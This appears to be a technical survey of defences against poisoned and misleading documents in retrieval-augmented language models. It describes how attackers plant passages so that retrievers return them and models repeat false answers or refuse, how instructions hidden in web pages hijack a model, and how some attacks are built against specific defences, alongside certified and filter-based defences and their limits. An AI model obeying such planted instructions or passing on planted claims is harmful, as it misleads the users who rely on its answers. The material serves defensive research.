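# Defences against poisoned and misleading documents in retrieval-augmented language models

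## How retrieved text changes an answer, and where a defence can act

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. The documents may come from the web, a company's files, or stored notes from earlier conversations. AI summaries in search engines work this way, as do many customer-support assistants. Retrieval can provide newer or more specialised facts than the model learned in training, and it lets readers check where an answer came from. But anyone who can plant or bias a document where the system will find it can change the answer.

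### One question, start to finish

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the study that most later work on the subject starts from, uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The system fetches documents from a collection called a corpus. One corpus in the study held 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia.

A component called the retriever converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and scores each passage T against the question Q:

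S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the two converters, which are sometimes the same program, and Sim is a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is usually five in the experiments below. The system then joins these passages, the question and a standing instruction into a single text, called the context, and the model uses the context to write its answer.

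A retriever selects passages for the context by scoring how closely they resemble the question. The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true, so a false passage about OpenAI's chief executive can score as high as a true one.

### What a poisoned document has to do

Retrieval poisoning means planting documents in a corpus so that the retriever returns them and they change the model's answer. Zou and colleagues split the attacker's task into two conditions. The planted passage must score high enough to be among the top k (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it has the passage as context (the generation condition).

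A planted passage rarely changes the answer unless it both reaches the model's context and steers the model towards the attacker's answer, so a defence only has to prevent one of the two. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, passages that an earlier attack had optimised only for retrieval reached the context nearly every time but produced the attacker's answer on 1% of questions. Passages optimised only to steer the model never reached the context, and the attacker's answer appeared on 2% of questions. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question that met both conditions, in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The model then gave the attacker's answer on 97% of Natural Questions and on 99% and 91% of two other question sets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The model was Google's PaLM 2, and the attacker needed no access to it or to the retriever.

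Those early figures are a poor guide to how vulnerable a given system is now. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions. When they added more correct documents to the corpus in two steps, success fell to 11% and then 3%, because correct passages now took most of the five retrieved places. The choice of model matters about as much. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, put five poisoned passages per question into a pool of ten and measured success rates of 23–40% on GPT-4o, depending on the question set, compared with 77–87% on the older and smaller Llama-2-13B.

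Newer models are not steadily safer, though. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one passage per question and used only questions that the system answered correctly without it. A PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 25–44% of questions with GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, compared with 40–66% with GPT-5.2 and 30–46% with GPT-5.5. The most effective of the five attack types they compared succeeded on 69–91% of questions with GPT-5.5.

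### Four threats that call for different defences

The planted false fact is the threat described so far. It works if the model accepts a claim.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document, which the model obeys as if its user had given it. A product page might contain an instruction, invisible to shoppers, for AI assistants to recommend the product. The document need not contain false statements. When Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a simple attack of this type, GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer on 91–99% of questions and GPT-5.5 on 53–57%.

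Some planted documents are meant to make a system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that make it reply "I don't know" to the question about OpenAI's chief executive, and broader ones that trigger a refusal whenever a question mentions OpenAI. Refusal attacks are worth separating from attacks that produce false answers, because the same defence can affect the two very differently. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, InstructRAG, a method that has the model reason about its passages before it answers, cut the success rate of one refusal attack from 87% to zero. It lowered the success rate of PoisonedRAG, which aims to produce false answers, only from 62% to 57%.

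The last threat needs no planted document. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, showed models 50 short posts about remote work and then asked for a company policy. Ten posts were always neutral. In one condition the other forty favoured the office, in another they favoured working from home, and in a third they split evenly. The small model Llama 3.2-3B recommended a remote-first policy in all 50 runs after the balanced posts and in all 50 after the remote-leaning ones. After the office-leaning posts it switched to a hybrid policy in 34 of 50. (Gemma 4-e4b, also a small model, recommended hybrid every time whatever it read, so the effect is far from universal.)

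The posts were synthetic opinions, but a search engine could produce the same slant from true documents alone. A filter would then have no malicious string to remove. Each document would be ordinary and relevant, and removing any one would leave the selection as slanted as before. Fetching the missing documents would help, but a defence that only inspects the retrieved ones cannot do this. Retrieval is meant to move the model's answer towards the evidence, so the model did not malfunction in any simple sense. The mistake was to treat these fifty posts as a fair sample.

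All four threats produce misleading context, the literature's term for text that pushes the model to a wrong or one-sided answer, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Why the model cannot simply trust itself

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. A knowledge conflict arises when the context and the parametric knowledge give different answers. A model that always answered from its parametric knowledge would be immune to every planted fact, but it would be useless as a RAG system, since the documents are there to correct that knowledge. For example, if a company changes its chief executive after the model is trained, the model can only get the new name from a retrieved page.

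A model that sides with the retrieved documents can also give wrong answers. Pham Van and Tran (2026) recall in *Don't Pick a Winner* that in May 2024 a public search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. The first answer was faithful to a retrieved forum joke, and the second to a retrieved satirical article.

One experiment measured the problem by holding each question fixed and changing only the context. On questions that each model answered correctly without documents, adding a wrong context cut accuracy to 8.2% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 12.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of Llama's loss came from declining to answer; it gave a wrong answer about 20% of the time. Answering from memory was also unreliable, since Qwen without documents was right on 43.4% of all questions and wrong on 44.6%.

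A little arithmetic shows why no fixed rule settles the matter. Score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and let π be the share of contexts that are right in a given deployment. A rule that ignores π then scores

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

which is a straight line between its score when every context is right, S(1), and its score when every context is wrong, S(0). With Qwen, methods that follow the context scored between 64 and 72 at the good end and between −57 and −74 at the bad end. Take a method at 70 and −65. If nine contexts in ten are right it scores 56.5, and once slightly more than half are wrong it does worse than a system that never answers. Whether "trust the documents" is a good rule therefore depends on how often the documents are wrong in that particular setting, and no single question reveals this. The mere fact of disagreement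 does not help, because it looks the same whichever side is mistaken.

### Where a defence can act

Defences exist at every stage from the corpus to the finished answer, and after it. Two of the places where they act, the activations and the attention heads, are inside the model. Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for every word or part of a word as the model processes text. Attention heads are components that select earlier words and copy information from them. A program with access to the model's weights can observe and change both.

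| Position | What the defence does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Checks documents, or their origin, before they enter | Control over what enters, and records of where it came from |
| Retriever | Changes the scoring, for example by weighting trusted sources | The retriever and its index |
| Filter | Removes suspect documents before the model reads them | The retrieved text, usually with an embedding model or a small language model |
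| Answer rule | Controls how the documents combine into an answer, for example by a vote | Calls to the model, often several per question; some rules also need its output probabilities |
| Monitor | Raises a flag while the model reads or answers | The model's attention or activations |
| Edit to activations | Shifts the model's computation during the answer | The ability to change activations as the model runs |
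| Tracing | Finds the documents responsible for a wrong answer | Stored questions, answers and retrieved documents, and usually further calls to a model |

A company that rents a model through a commercial interface can use most of these defences, but it normally needs the model's weights to use monitors and edits. Defences that use output probabilities are an intermediate case, because some vendors provide only some of those probabilities.

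Defences differ in what they assume as much as in the access they need. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a question-answering system for building regulations that discards any document missing from a manifest, a list of the documents that belong in the corpus. The share of poisoned material that the retriever returned fell from 0.969 to 0.000. The system does not check whether a document is true, so a false document on the list would pass, and nobody can write such a list for the open web. GuardRAG, a filter by Jiao and colleagues, needs no list. It fetches twice the usual number of passages, groups them by embedding similarity and drops the group that is most suspiciously large, tight and close to the question. This assumes that the attacker plants several similar passages, because a single passage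 forms no group.

Later in the pipeline, the answer rule RobustRAG has the model answer from passages in isolation before combining the results, so that one bad passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. Two monitors look for signs of poisoning, RevPRAG in the model's activations and AV Filter in its attention. Among the edits, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes a steering vector that carries over from one type of knowledge conflict to another. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. RAGForensics starts from a bad answer and traces it back to the passages that caused it.

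Researchers have spread their effort unevenly over these positions. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies published up to April 2026 by the stage at which each attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 begin by planting something in the corpus, but only four of the 56 defence papers act there, and two of those four are tracing methods used after the damage is done. Almost all researchers working on defences therefore assume that the poison is already in the corpus.

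### How to read the numbers

The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Most studies use string matching, which counts a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. This made little difference for PoisonedRAG. String matching gave a success rate of 97% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, and Zou and colleagues got 92% when they read the answers themselves. String matching becomes unreliable when the model discusses conflicting claims, because it counts an output such as "one source names Tim Cook, but this is wrong" as a success.

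Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how much string matching can distort a comparison of defences. They ran 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each. Without a defence, string matching counted 60 successful attacks, but a language model acting as judge found that only 35 answers endorsed the false target. With TrustRAG, a defence that clusters the passages and resolves conflicts among them, the string count was still 60, but the endorsement count fell to 11. The judge left about ten answers undecided in each case, so its counts are not exact, but they show an effect of TrustRAG that string matching missed.

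They ran each question with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with the defence off and on, which also revealed a harm that the success rate doesn't show. By string matching, TrustRAG had prevented 20 of the attacker's answers and introduced 20 on other questions. When they read those cases themselves, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and 6 of the introductions, so the defence did help, but it also caused some errors.

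An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the system is refusing to answer. With its full set of defences, the building-regulation system reached zero but declined to answer 76% of queries, and it declined 73% on clean material. Evaluations need to report attack success alongside accuracy on ordinary questions, because a system that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of zero.

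Filters and monitors have their own performance measures. A detector gives each document a suspicion score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that the detector lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean ones that it blocks. The operating point is the threshold used in deployment, together with the two resulting rates. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned document above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

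Suppose that four poisoned documents score 0.45, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.30, and five clean ones score 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. There are 20 pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, and the poisoned one scores higher in 19 of them, which makes the AUROC 0.95. The threshold decides what that ranking is worth:

| Threshold | Poisoned let through | Miss rate | Clean blocked | False-positive rate | AUROC |
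|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.38 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.95 |

The top row is realistic. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested their own detector, which had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of poisoned documents at the threshold it used. A threshold set to block 5% of clean documents would have cut the misses to 32.1%. They also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences, 12 of which gave no false-positive rate at the operating point. That omission matters because most documents in most systems are clean. At a 5% false-positive rate, with five clean passages per question and independent errors, about 23% of questions lose at least one clean passage.

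### What each kind of evidence can show

Xu and colleagues warn that the headline figures from studies of these defences cannot be put into one ranking, because the studies use different targets, attackers' budgets and measures.

Field observations of assistants in public use can show that problems, including real campaigns to plant text, occur outside the laboratory. They provide only weak evidence about causes, because nobody controls what else changes between answers. Behavioural experiments control for this. In Usman's experiment, only the mix of posts changes, so the mix must cause the shift in the model's advice. However, the experiment covers a single topic and does not show what happened inside the model.

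Internal measurements partly address that gap. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the model's activations whether the context is poisoned. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, and the probe may have learned an accidental feature of the poisoned texts, such as their length. A causal intervention goes further by changing an attention head or a direction in the activations and checking whether the answer changes too. If it does, that component plays a part in the answer, at least for the prompts tested. A defence also requires a separate measurement of how the same change affects the model's use of good documents.

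Benchmarks test several defences against the same attacks on the same questions, so their results can be compared directly. But if the poisoned documents share a giveaway, a filter can score almost perfectly by detecting it. Kumar and Sahaym trace some of the best published results to a quirk in how PoisonedRAG builds its passages. Re-tests remove the giveaway or add an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs documents with it in mind. A re-test can disprove a defence's claim to general protection but can't prove it, because it covers only the attacks somebody thought to try. Xu and colleagues found few defences that had been tested against an adaptive attacker.

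Only a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried. In this literature, a certificate is a proof that no attacker within a stated budget can change a given answer beyond a stated bound. RobustRAG provides such certificates if good evidence outweighs bad among the retrieved passages. Xu and colleagues report that its certified accuracy is 69–71% on a multiple-choice question set and 31–38% on the open-ended version.

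## Proofs that a few bad documents cannot change the answer

RobustRAG limits how much each passage can affect the answer, which makes a proof possible without listing everything an attacker might write. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer from each passage alone, or from small groups of passages, and then combine the answers under a rule that caps the influence of each. If the model answers from ten passages separately and one is bad, the other nine answers are the same as they would have been without it.

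This method, called isolate-then-aggregate, provided the first robustness certificate for RAG. The proof assumes an attacker who can know the whole system, write anything in the bad passages and place them at any rank. It limits only the number of bad passages, k′. Each one pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the top k, so k − k′ honest passages remain.

The logic is simplest for multiple-choice questions, because each separate answer counts as a vote. Suppose six honest passages lead to option A and two to option B. One bad passage can raise B to three votes, but A still wins. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the honest passages is greater than k′. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, this rule gave the certified accuracy of 69–71% mentioned earlier, with one bad passage in ten. Without an attack, the small models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B answered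 81% and 78% of the questions correctly.

### Counting keywords

Free-form answers cannot vote so easily, because "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" are different strings. RobustRAG's first rule for such answers counts keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know". Let n be the number of real answers.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A word that appears ten times in one answer still counts once.
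3. The program keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold, μ = min(αn, β). For short answers Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3.
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order and without any passages.

The certificate relies on the fact that each bad passage can add at most one to a keyword's count and cannot reduce it. Let n now be the number of honest answers, and suppose that j of the k′ bad passages also produce an answer, while the rest make the model reply "I don't know". The threshold is then min(α(n + j), β), and a keyword that appears in c honest answers has a final count between c and c + j. The keyword is certain to be kept if c reaches the threshold, and certain to be excluded if c + j falls short of it. Otherwise, the attacker can determine whether it is kept.

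The certifying program therefore goes through every value of j from 0 to k′ and every combination of the keywords that the attacker controls. It has the model answer from each resulting list, and it certifies the question only if all the answers are right. (If the attacker controls more than about 15 keywords, the lists become too many to check and the question counts as uncertified.)

A false name that no honest answer contains has c = 0. It stays out whatever the attacker does if

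min(α(n + k′), β) > k′

which is the same as requiring β > k′ and n > k′(1 − α)/α. At α = 0.2, the honest passages have to produce more than four answers for every bad passage. The correct name also has to clear the threshold, so it needs to appear in at least k′ + 1 honest answers to be sure of a place.

For the question about OpenAI's chief executive, a system might retrieve ten passages, one of them bad. Of the nine honest passages, six might yield "Altman", two no answer, and one, from an old article about an interim appointment, "Murati". The bad passage promotes "Cook". If there is a second bad passage, one of the "Altman" passages drops out of the top ten.

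| Settings | Bad passages | Threshold | "Altman" | "Murati" | "Cook" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, β = 3 | 1 | 1.6 | Count 6–7, must survive | Count 1–2, attacker decides | Count 0–1, cannot enter |
| α = 0.2, β = 3 | 2 | 1.6 | Count 5–7, must survive | Count 1–3, attacker decides | Count 0–2, can enter |
| α = 0.4, β = 4 | 2 | 3.2 | Count 5–7, must survive | Count 1–3, cannot enter | Count 0–2, cannot enter |

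The thresholds assume that every bad passage produces an answer. The cases in which some don't are no worse here. In the top row, the model can receive only two lists, "Altman" or "Altman, Murati", and the question has a certificate if the model answers correctly from both. In the middle row there is no certificate. More answers from good passages would not help, because even if all eight gave one, the threshold would be 2 and two bad passages would reach it. The short-answer settings can therefore never exclude a false name that two passages in ten support.

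The stricter settings in the bottom row can, but a correct name that only three honest passages support would then miss the threshold. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean passages.

### Adding up next-word probabilities

A list of keywords loses too much when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG's second rule works while the model is writing. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next word a probability. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage that seems to contain an answer, using that passage and the text written so far. It then adds up each word's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the word with the highest total comes next. Otherwise, RobustRAG uses the word the model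 would choose without any documents.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so k′ bad passages can change the gap between two words by at most k′. Let G be the gap between the top two words, counting only the honest passages. If G > η + k′, the leading word always wins. If G is at most η + k′ but greater than |η − k′|, the attacker can choose between the leading word and the no-document word, but cannot introduce a third. If G is positive and no greater than η − k′, the no-document word always wins. Otherwise, the attacker might insert a word of its own, and the certificate fails. The certifying program follows every remaining branch and takes the worst finished answer.

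For short answers η is 0, so the gap has to exceed k′ at every word. For biographies Xiang and colleagues also tried η = 4. Against one bad passage, every positive gap then falls under one of the three guarantees, so certification almost never fails outright. The price is that the model writes more of the biography from memory. Mistral-7B's biographies scored 78.4 out of 100 without a defence, 71.2 with η = 1 and 63.4 with η = 4, while the certified scores moved the other way, from 45.6 to 51.2. (The 45.6 is an estimate from a sample of the possible answers.)

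The same model scored 59.4 with no documents. Planted documents cannot lower that score, so a certificate should be compared with it. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B answered 30% of questions correctly without documents, and RobustRAG certified 26% or 29%, depending on the rule. With only 100 questions, those figures are hard to tell apart. RobustRAG still had a clear advantage on clean passages, where its accuracy was 61–62%, but it did not raise worst-case accuracy. On RealtimeQA, it raised worst-case accuracy from the 8% that the model answered correctly without documents to a certified 37–38%.

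Measured attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow for. Under two standard attacks, Mistral-7B with keyword counting kept 72% accuracy on RealtimeQA, nearly twice its certified figure. Either those attacks were far from the worst possible, or the bound is loose. Computing a certificate also requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate the system but not to check whether the reply to a user's new question is protected.

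### A graph of contradictions

The keyword rule's final answer comes from a few words, which is most harmful for long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents, then gives the chosen documents to the model together.

The model first answers from each document alone, and the system drops documents that yield "I don't know". A smaller natural language inference model, trained to judge whether two statements agree, contradict each other or neither, then compares every pair of answers. The system builds a graph with a line between any two documents whose answers contradict each other, then searches for the largest set of documents with no lines among them. If two sets are equally large, it uses the one with the higher-ranked documents, on the grounds that a search engine's top places are harder to capture.

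Suppose that the checker is perfect, that six of ten documents are honest and agree with one another, and that each of the four bad documents contradicts all six. The honest documents form a consistent set of six. Any consistent set that includes a bad document must leave out all the honest ones, so it has at most four members. The largest consistent set is therefore the honest one, and the same argument holds whenever bad documents are in the minority.

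Real checkers make mistakes, and the theorem that allows for them is much weaker. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are bad and that the checker's errors are independent and rare. The chance that a bad document gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With fifteen documents, three of them bad, and the theorem's adjustable constant set to 1/4, an example value from Shen and colleagues, the proof requires the checker to see a false contradiction in at most about 2% of honest pairs and to miss at most about 25% of real contradictions. The checker's published accuracy is 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests have three possible verdicts, so the figures don't translate directly, but they don't show that the checker is good enough.

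Even if it is, the proof bounds the probability of one of the two kinds of failure by exp(−(m − 1)/24), where m is the number of honest documents. With twelve honest documents the bound is 63%, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee, and it takes 73 to bring it down to 5%.

For ordinary sizes, the evidence comes from simulation instead. When the checker wrongly found contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions, bad documents almost never entered the largest set until about three in ten or seven in twenty documents were bad. These simulations also treat errors as independent. Honest answers tend to be alike, so if an attacker finds wording that the checker misjudges against one of them, it will probably work against the others.

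Shen and colleagues tested an attack aimed at the checker, on a version of the system that draws 20 small samples from 50 documents and favours those ranked higher. When the bad document ranked first, the attack raised how often it appeared in the final selection from 61% to 72%. Accuracy did not fall (55% before, 58% after), because the wording that got past the checker was also less effective at misleading the model. When the bad document ranked 50th, it entered the selection on under 1% of questions with either attack.

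The practical results are better than the theorem. With ten documents and GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on Natural Questions was 66% with the defence and 67% without it. An injected instruction in the top-ranked document lowered accuracy to 60% with the defence and 31% without it. On biographies, with clean documents, the system scored 80 out of 100, compared with 81 without the defence and 61 for RobustRAG.

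### Two defences that look for a cluster

RobustRAG's proof covers any text the attacker might write. ReliabilityRAG's proof holds only if bad documents contradict good ones. The next two defences rely on assumptions about where documents lie in embedding space, and their guarantees are harder to connect to the answer.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It represents each combination by joining its passages' embeddings end to end, then measures the angle between every two combinations. For each combination, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all 56 lie, and it chooses the combination for which this angle is smallest. It then averages the embeddings of the three passages in that combination and gives the model this average instead of the text.

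The method requires most combinations to contain no bad passage. If one of eight passages is bad, 35 of the 56 possible combinations of three are clean. If two are bad, only 20 are clean, so the method cannot tolerate a quarter of the passages being bad.

If the condition holds, the chosen centre moves by at most 3R̂, where R̂ is an angle that the program computes for each question. This limits movement in embedding space but doesn't bound the answer, and Tan and colleagues report no certified accuracy. The bounds are also wide, averaging 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, and up to 2.34 radians for Vicuna-7B. For comparison, two embeddings at a right angle (1.57 radians) have a cosine similarity of zero. To conclude that the chosen combination contains no bad passage, Tan and colleagues must also assume that every combination with a bad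 passage lies clearly apart from the main cluster of clean ones.

PRA-RAG also did well as an ordinary defence in its paper's tests. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. Injected instructions are outside its scope.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the documents' text unchanged and removes the documents that differ most from the rest. It runs a separate encoder model on the question alone and then on the question with each document, and records how each document shifts the encoder's activations. It shortens unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which should remove the topic that all the documents share. It then finds the geometric median of the resulting residuals, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and scores each document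 by its residual's angle to that point and to its nearest neighbours. It passes only the best-scoring documents, at most half of the total, to the language model.

Under their theorem, the selection contains exactly half of the documents (rounded up), and none of them is bad. The theorem assumes that bad documents are in the minority, that honest residuals form a tight group some distance from zero, and that bad residuals point in clearly different directions.

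The second of these assumptions is stricter than it sounds. It requires the average of the honest residuals to be longer than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two of them. All the residuals sum to zero after the subtraction, so with nine honest documents and one bad one, the honest average is one ninth as long as the bad residual and points the opposite way. The bad residual must therefore be more than eleven times as long as the largest distance between honest residuals. With no bad document, the honest residuals average exactly zero, so the assumption cannot hold.

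The proof does not cover an attacker whose document stands out less than this, so it is not a certificate in RobustRAG's sense, where the attacker's budget is the only restriction. In tests, though, RAGSentinel kept the success rate of three attacks at or below 11% across three question sets and three models, with one bad document in ten. Attacks designed against its individual steps raised the success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to at most 11%. Those attackers knew the method but could not query the encoder. Quan and colleagues leave open how well the defence would work against attackers who can.

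### Accuracy and cost

The figures below are for Mistral-7B. Each study used its own hardware and questions, so the undefended figures in brackets are the fair comparison for each row.

| Defence | Certified accuracy, one bad passage | Clean accuracy (undefended) | Model calls for ten passages | Seconds per question (undefended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | 38% on RealtimeQA, 26% on Natural Questions | 71% (69%) on RealtimeQA | 11 | 1.22 (0.44) |
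| ReliabilityRAG | None reported | 60% (56%) on Natural Questions | 11, plus up to 45 comparisons by the checker | 0.61 (0.17) |
| PRA-RAG | None reported | 60% (61%) on Natural Questions | 1, plus embeddings | About 6, with eight passages |
| RAGSentinel | None in the main results | 69% (71%) on Natural Questions | 1, plus 11 encoder passes | 0.99 (0.49) |

Ten of the eleven calls process one short passage each and can run in parallel, so the total time is less than eleven times that of a single call, but a company that pays per call still pays for all eleven. RobustRAG can make fewer calls by grouping passages. With Mistral-7B and the probability rule on RealtimeQA, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of clean accuracy, but they weakened the certificate because one bad passage then corrupts its whole group. PRA-RAG makes only one call to the answering model, but the number of combinations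 grows quickly with the number of passages. With sixteen passages, it took about 68 seconds per question. Tan and colleagues cut this to about 11 seconds by using a sample of 200 combinations instead of the full list.

The clean-accuracy column makes RAGSentinel look somewhat better than it is, because dropping half of the documents harms some models more than others. With Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel lowered clean accuracy from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA.

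### Where the guarantees end

All four proofs stop holding once there are more bad documents than they allow for, and PoisonedRAG's five passages per question can take every place in a system that retrieves only five. With five bad passages in ten, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was zero. With RAGSentinel, the attacker's answers outnumbered correct ones once about four documents in ten were bad, even though most were still honest. In a test with four bad documents in ten, ReliabilityRAG kept about 52% accuracy on RealtimeQA and RobustRAG about 26%. These defences therefore depend on something earlier in the pipeline, such as a search engine's spam controls, to keep the number of bad documents small.

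The protection depends on the number of useful documents, which may be very small. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 19–31% of the documents they retrieved through Google contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the question set. For their tests with several bad documents, they replaced the irrelevant documents with reworded copies of the useful ones, so those results describe an unusually favourable collection.

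If only one good document exists, RobustRAG can't guarantee that the correct answer will be included when there is even one bad document, because the correct name would need to appear in the answers from two good documents. ReliabilityRAG would have a tie and break it by search ranking. RAGSentinel might discard the good document as an outlier among nine irrelevant ones. No rule that relies only on the documents can do much better, since a human reader with one page for each answer and no other information would also be guessing.

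Some questions need facts from several documents. To find out which company OpenAI's chief executive ran before, a system may need one page that names the person and another that describes their career. A model given only one of these pages can't answer. Xiang and colleagues limit RobustRAG to questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting the others into simpler ones. The size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, Quan and colleagues measured 55–57% clean accuracy for RobustRAG across three models, compared with 71–76% without the defence. Tan and colleagues found a drop from 55% to 44% for Vicuna-7B, but none for Mistral-7B.

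Honest documents can also disagree, and the largest group may be wrong. In the weeks after a company changes its chief executive, most pages still name the old one. A defence that favours agreement would treat the few current pages as suspect and give the outdated name more reliably than an undefended system. RobustRAG's certificate would not count this question as protected, because it checks against the correct answer, but the user would still receive the wrong name. On questions with several defensible answers, ReliabilityRAG keeps the most widely shared view, or the highest-ranked one in a tie, and drops the rest. Shen and colleagues suggest that a later version could detect several large, consistent groups of documents and present each view, or ask the user what they meant.

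## Benchmark tests of filters on documents

RobustRAG and the other defences with proofs lose their guarantees once bad documents fill too many of the retrieved places. Filters are meant to prevent this by removing bad documents before the model reads them, and a few related defences by stopping the retriever from returning them. None of these methods comes with a proof about the answer. The evidence for them comes from attack tests, most of which the methods' designers ran.

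### Checks at the corpus and the retriever

A defence called RAGShield is based on provenance checks, which test where a document came from rather than whether its claims are true. In one common form, the publisher digitally signs each document with a secret key, and the document is added to the corpus only if the signature matches the text and the publisher is on an approved list. Changing a single word invalidates the signature. The manifest that kept poisoned material out of the building-regulation system is a simpler check of the same type. Both methods can still admit false documents, because an approved author can be mistaken or dishonest.

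*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that work inside the retriever and need no list of publishers. Both assume that an attacker adds text to an off-topic document to make it rank highly for a chosen question.

RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and computes an embedding for each. It then averages the embeddings of every combination of, say, two fragments, so each document has several embeddings instead of one. The retriever runs a separate search for each combination, and the documents that appear in the most result lists go to the model. The method relies on a fragment having much the same embedding as its whole document. Some retrievers, such as Contriever, learn this directly because their training treats a random piece of a document as equivalent to the whole.

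Suppose a gardening article has three fragments, and an attacker's addition gives one of them a score of 0.9 for a question about OpenAI while the others score 0.1. If the retriever scores by dot product, averaging the embeddings of two fragments also averages their scores, so the three possible pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A legitimate page whose fragments all score 0.6 ranks above the article in every search. Joining the fragments' text before computing the embedding would lose this protection, because the attacker's addition could then dominate the embedding.

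RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides a few words at a time in each. If hiding some words lowers the document's similarity to the question by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes those words. It then ranks the documents again and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A document that ranked high because of a short inserted string drops down the list.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on Natural Questions and a set of finance questions, using four retrievers and four types of attack, and report consistent reductions in attack success. An attack counted as successful if the retriever returned at least one poisoned document, so the results don't show how often the answer changed. The attack model also suits the defences, which work by diluting or deleting foreign text. A PoisonedRAG passage discusses the question's subject throughout, so it should contain less foreign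 text.

Another option is to retrain the retriever. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning to correct passages, then trained a retriever to rank each altered passage below its original. (Two unrelated works are also called RAGuard, one of them a fact-checking dataset.) With 10% of the Natural Questions data poisoned, attack success fell from 10.1% to 7.2%. With 5% poisoned, it rose from 6.1% to 9.1%, but the difference may be a single question. The smallest test had 33 questions open to attack, and the two rates match, after rounding, two and three successful attacks out of 33.

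### Scoring passages one at a time

The oldest kind of filter on retrieved text measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a passage. If the model gives the i-th of n words the probability pᵢ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A passage has a perplexity of 20 if a language model assigns each word a one-in-twenty chance. The filter removes passages with perplexity above a threshold, on the assumption that poisoned text reads unnaturally.

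In some attacks, a program searches for whatever string of characters will raise the retrieval score. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that perplexity detects such strings but cannot tell fluent poisoned documents from clean ones. Language models now write most poisoned passages, so most are fluent.

A related filter measures the length of a passage's embedding vector. A dot-product retriever can give a passage a higher score when its vector is longer, so an attacker who optimises passages for retrieval may produce some with unusually long vectors.

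### Looking for a group

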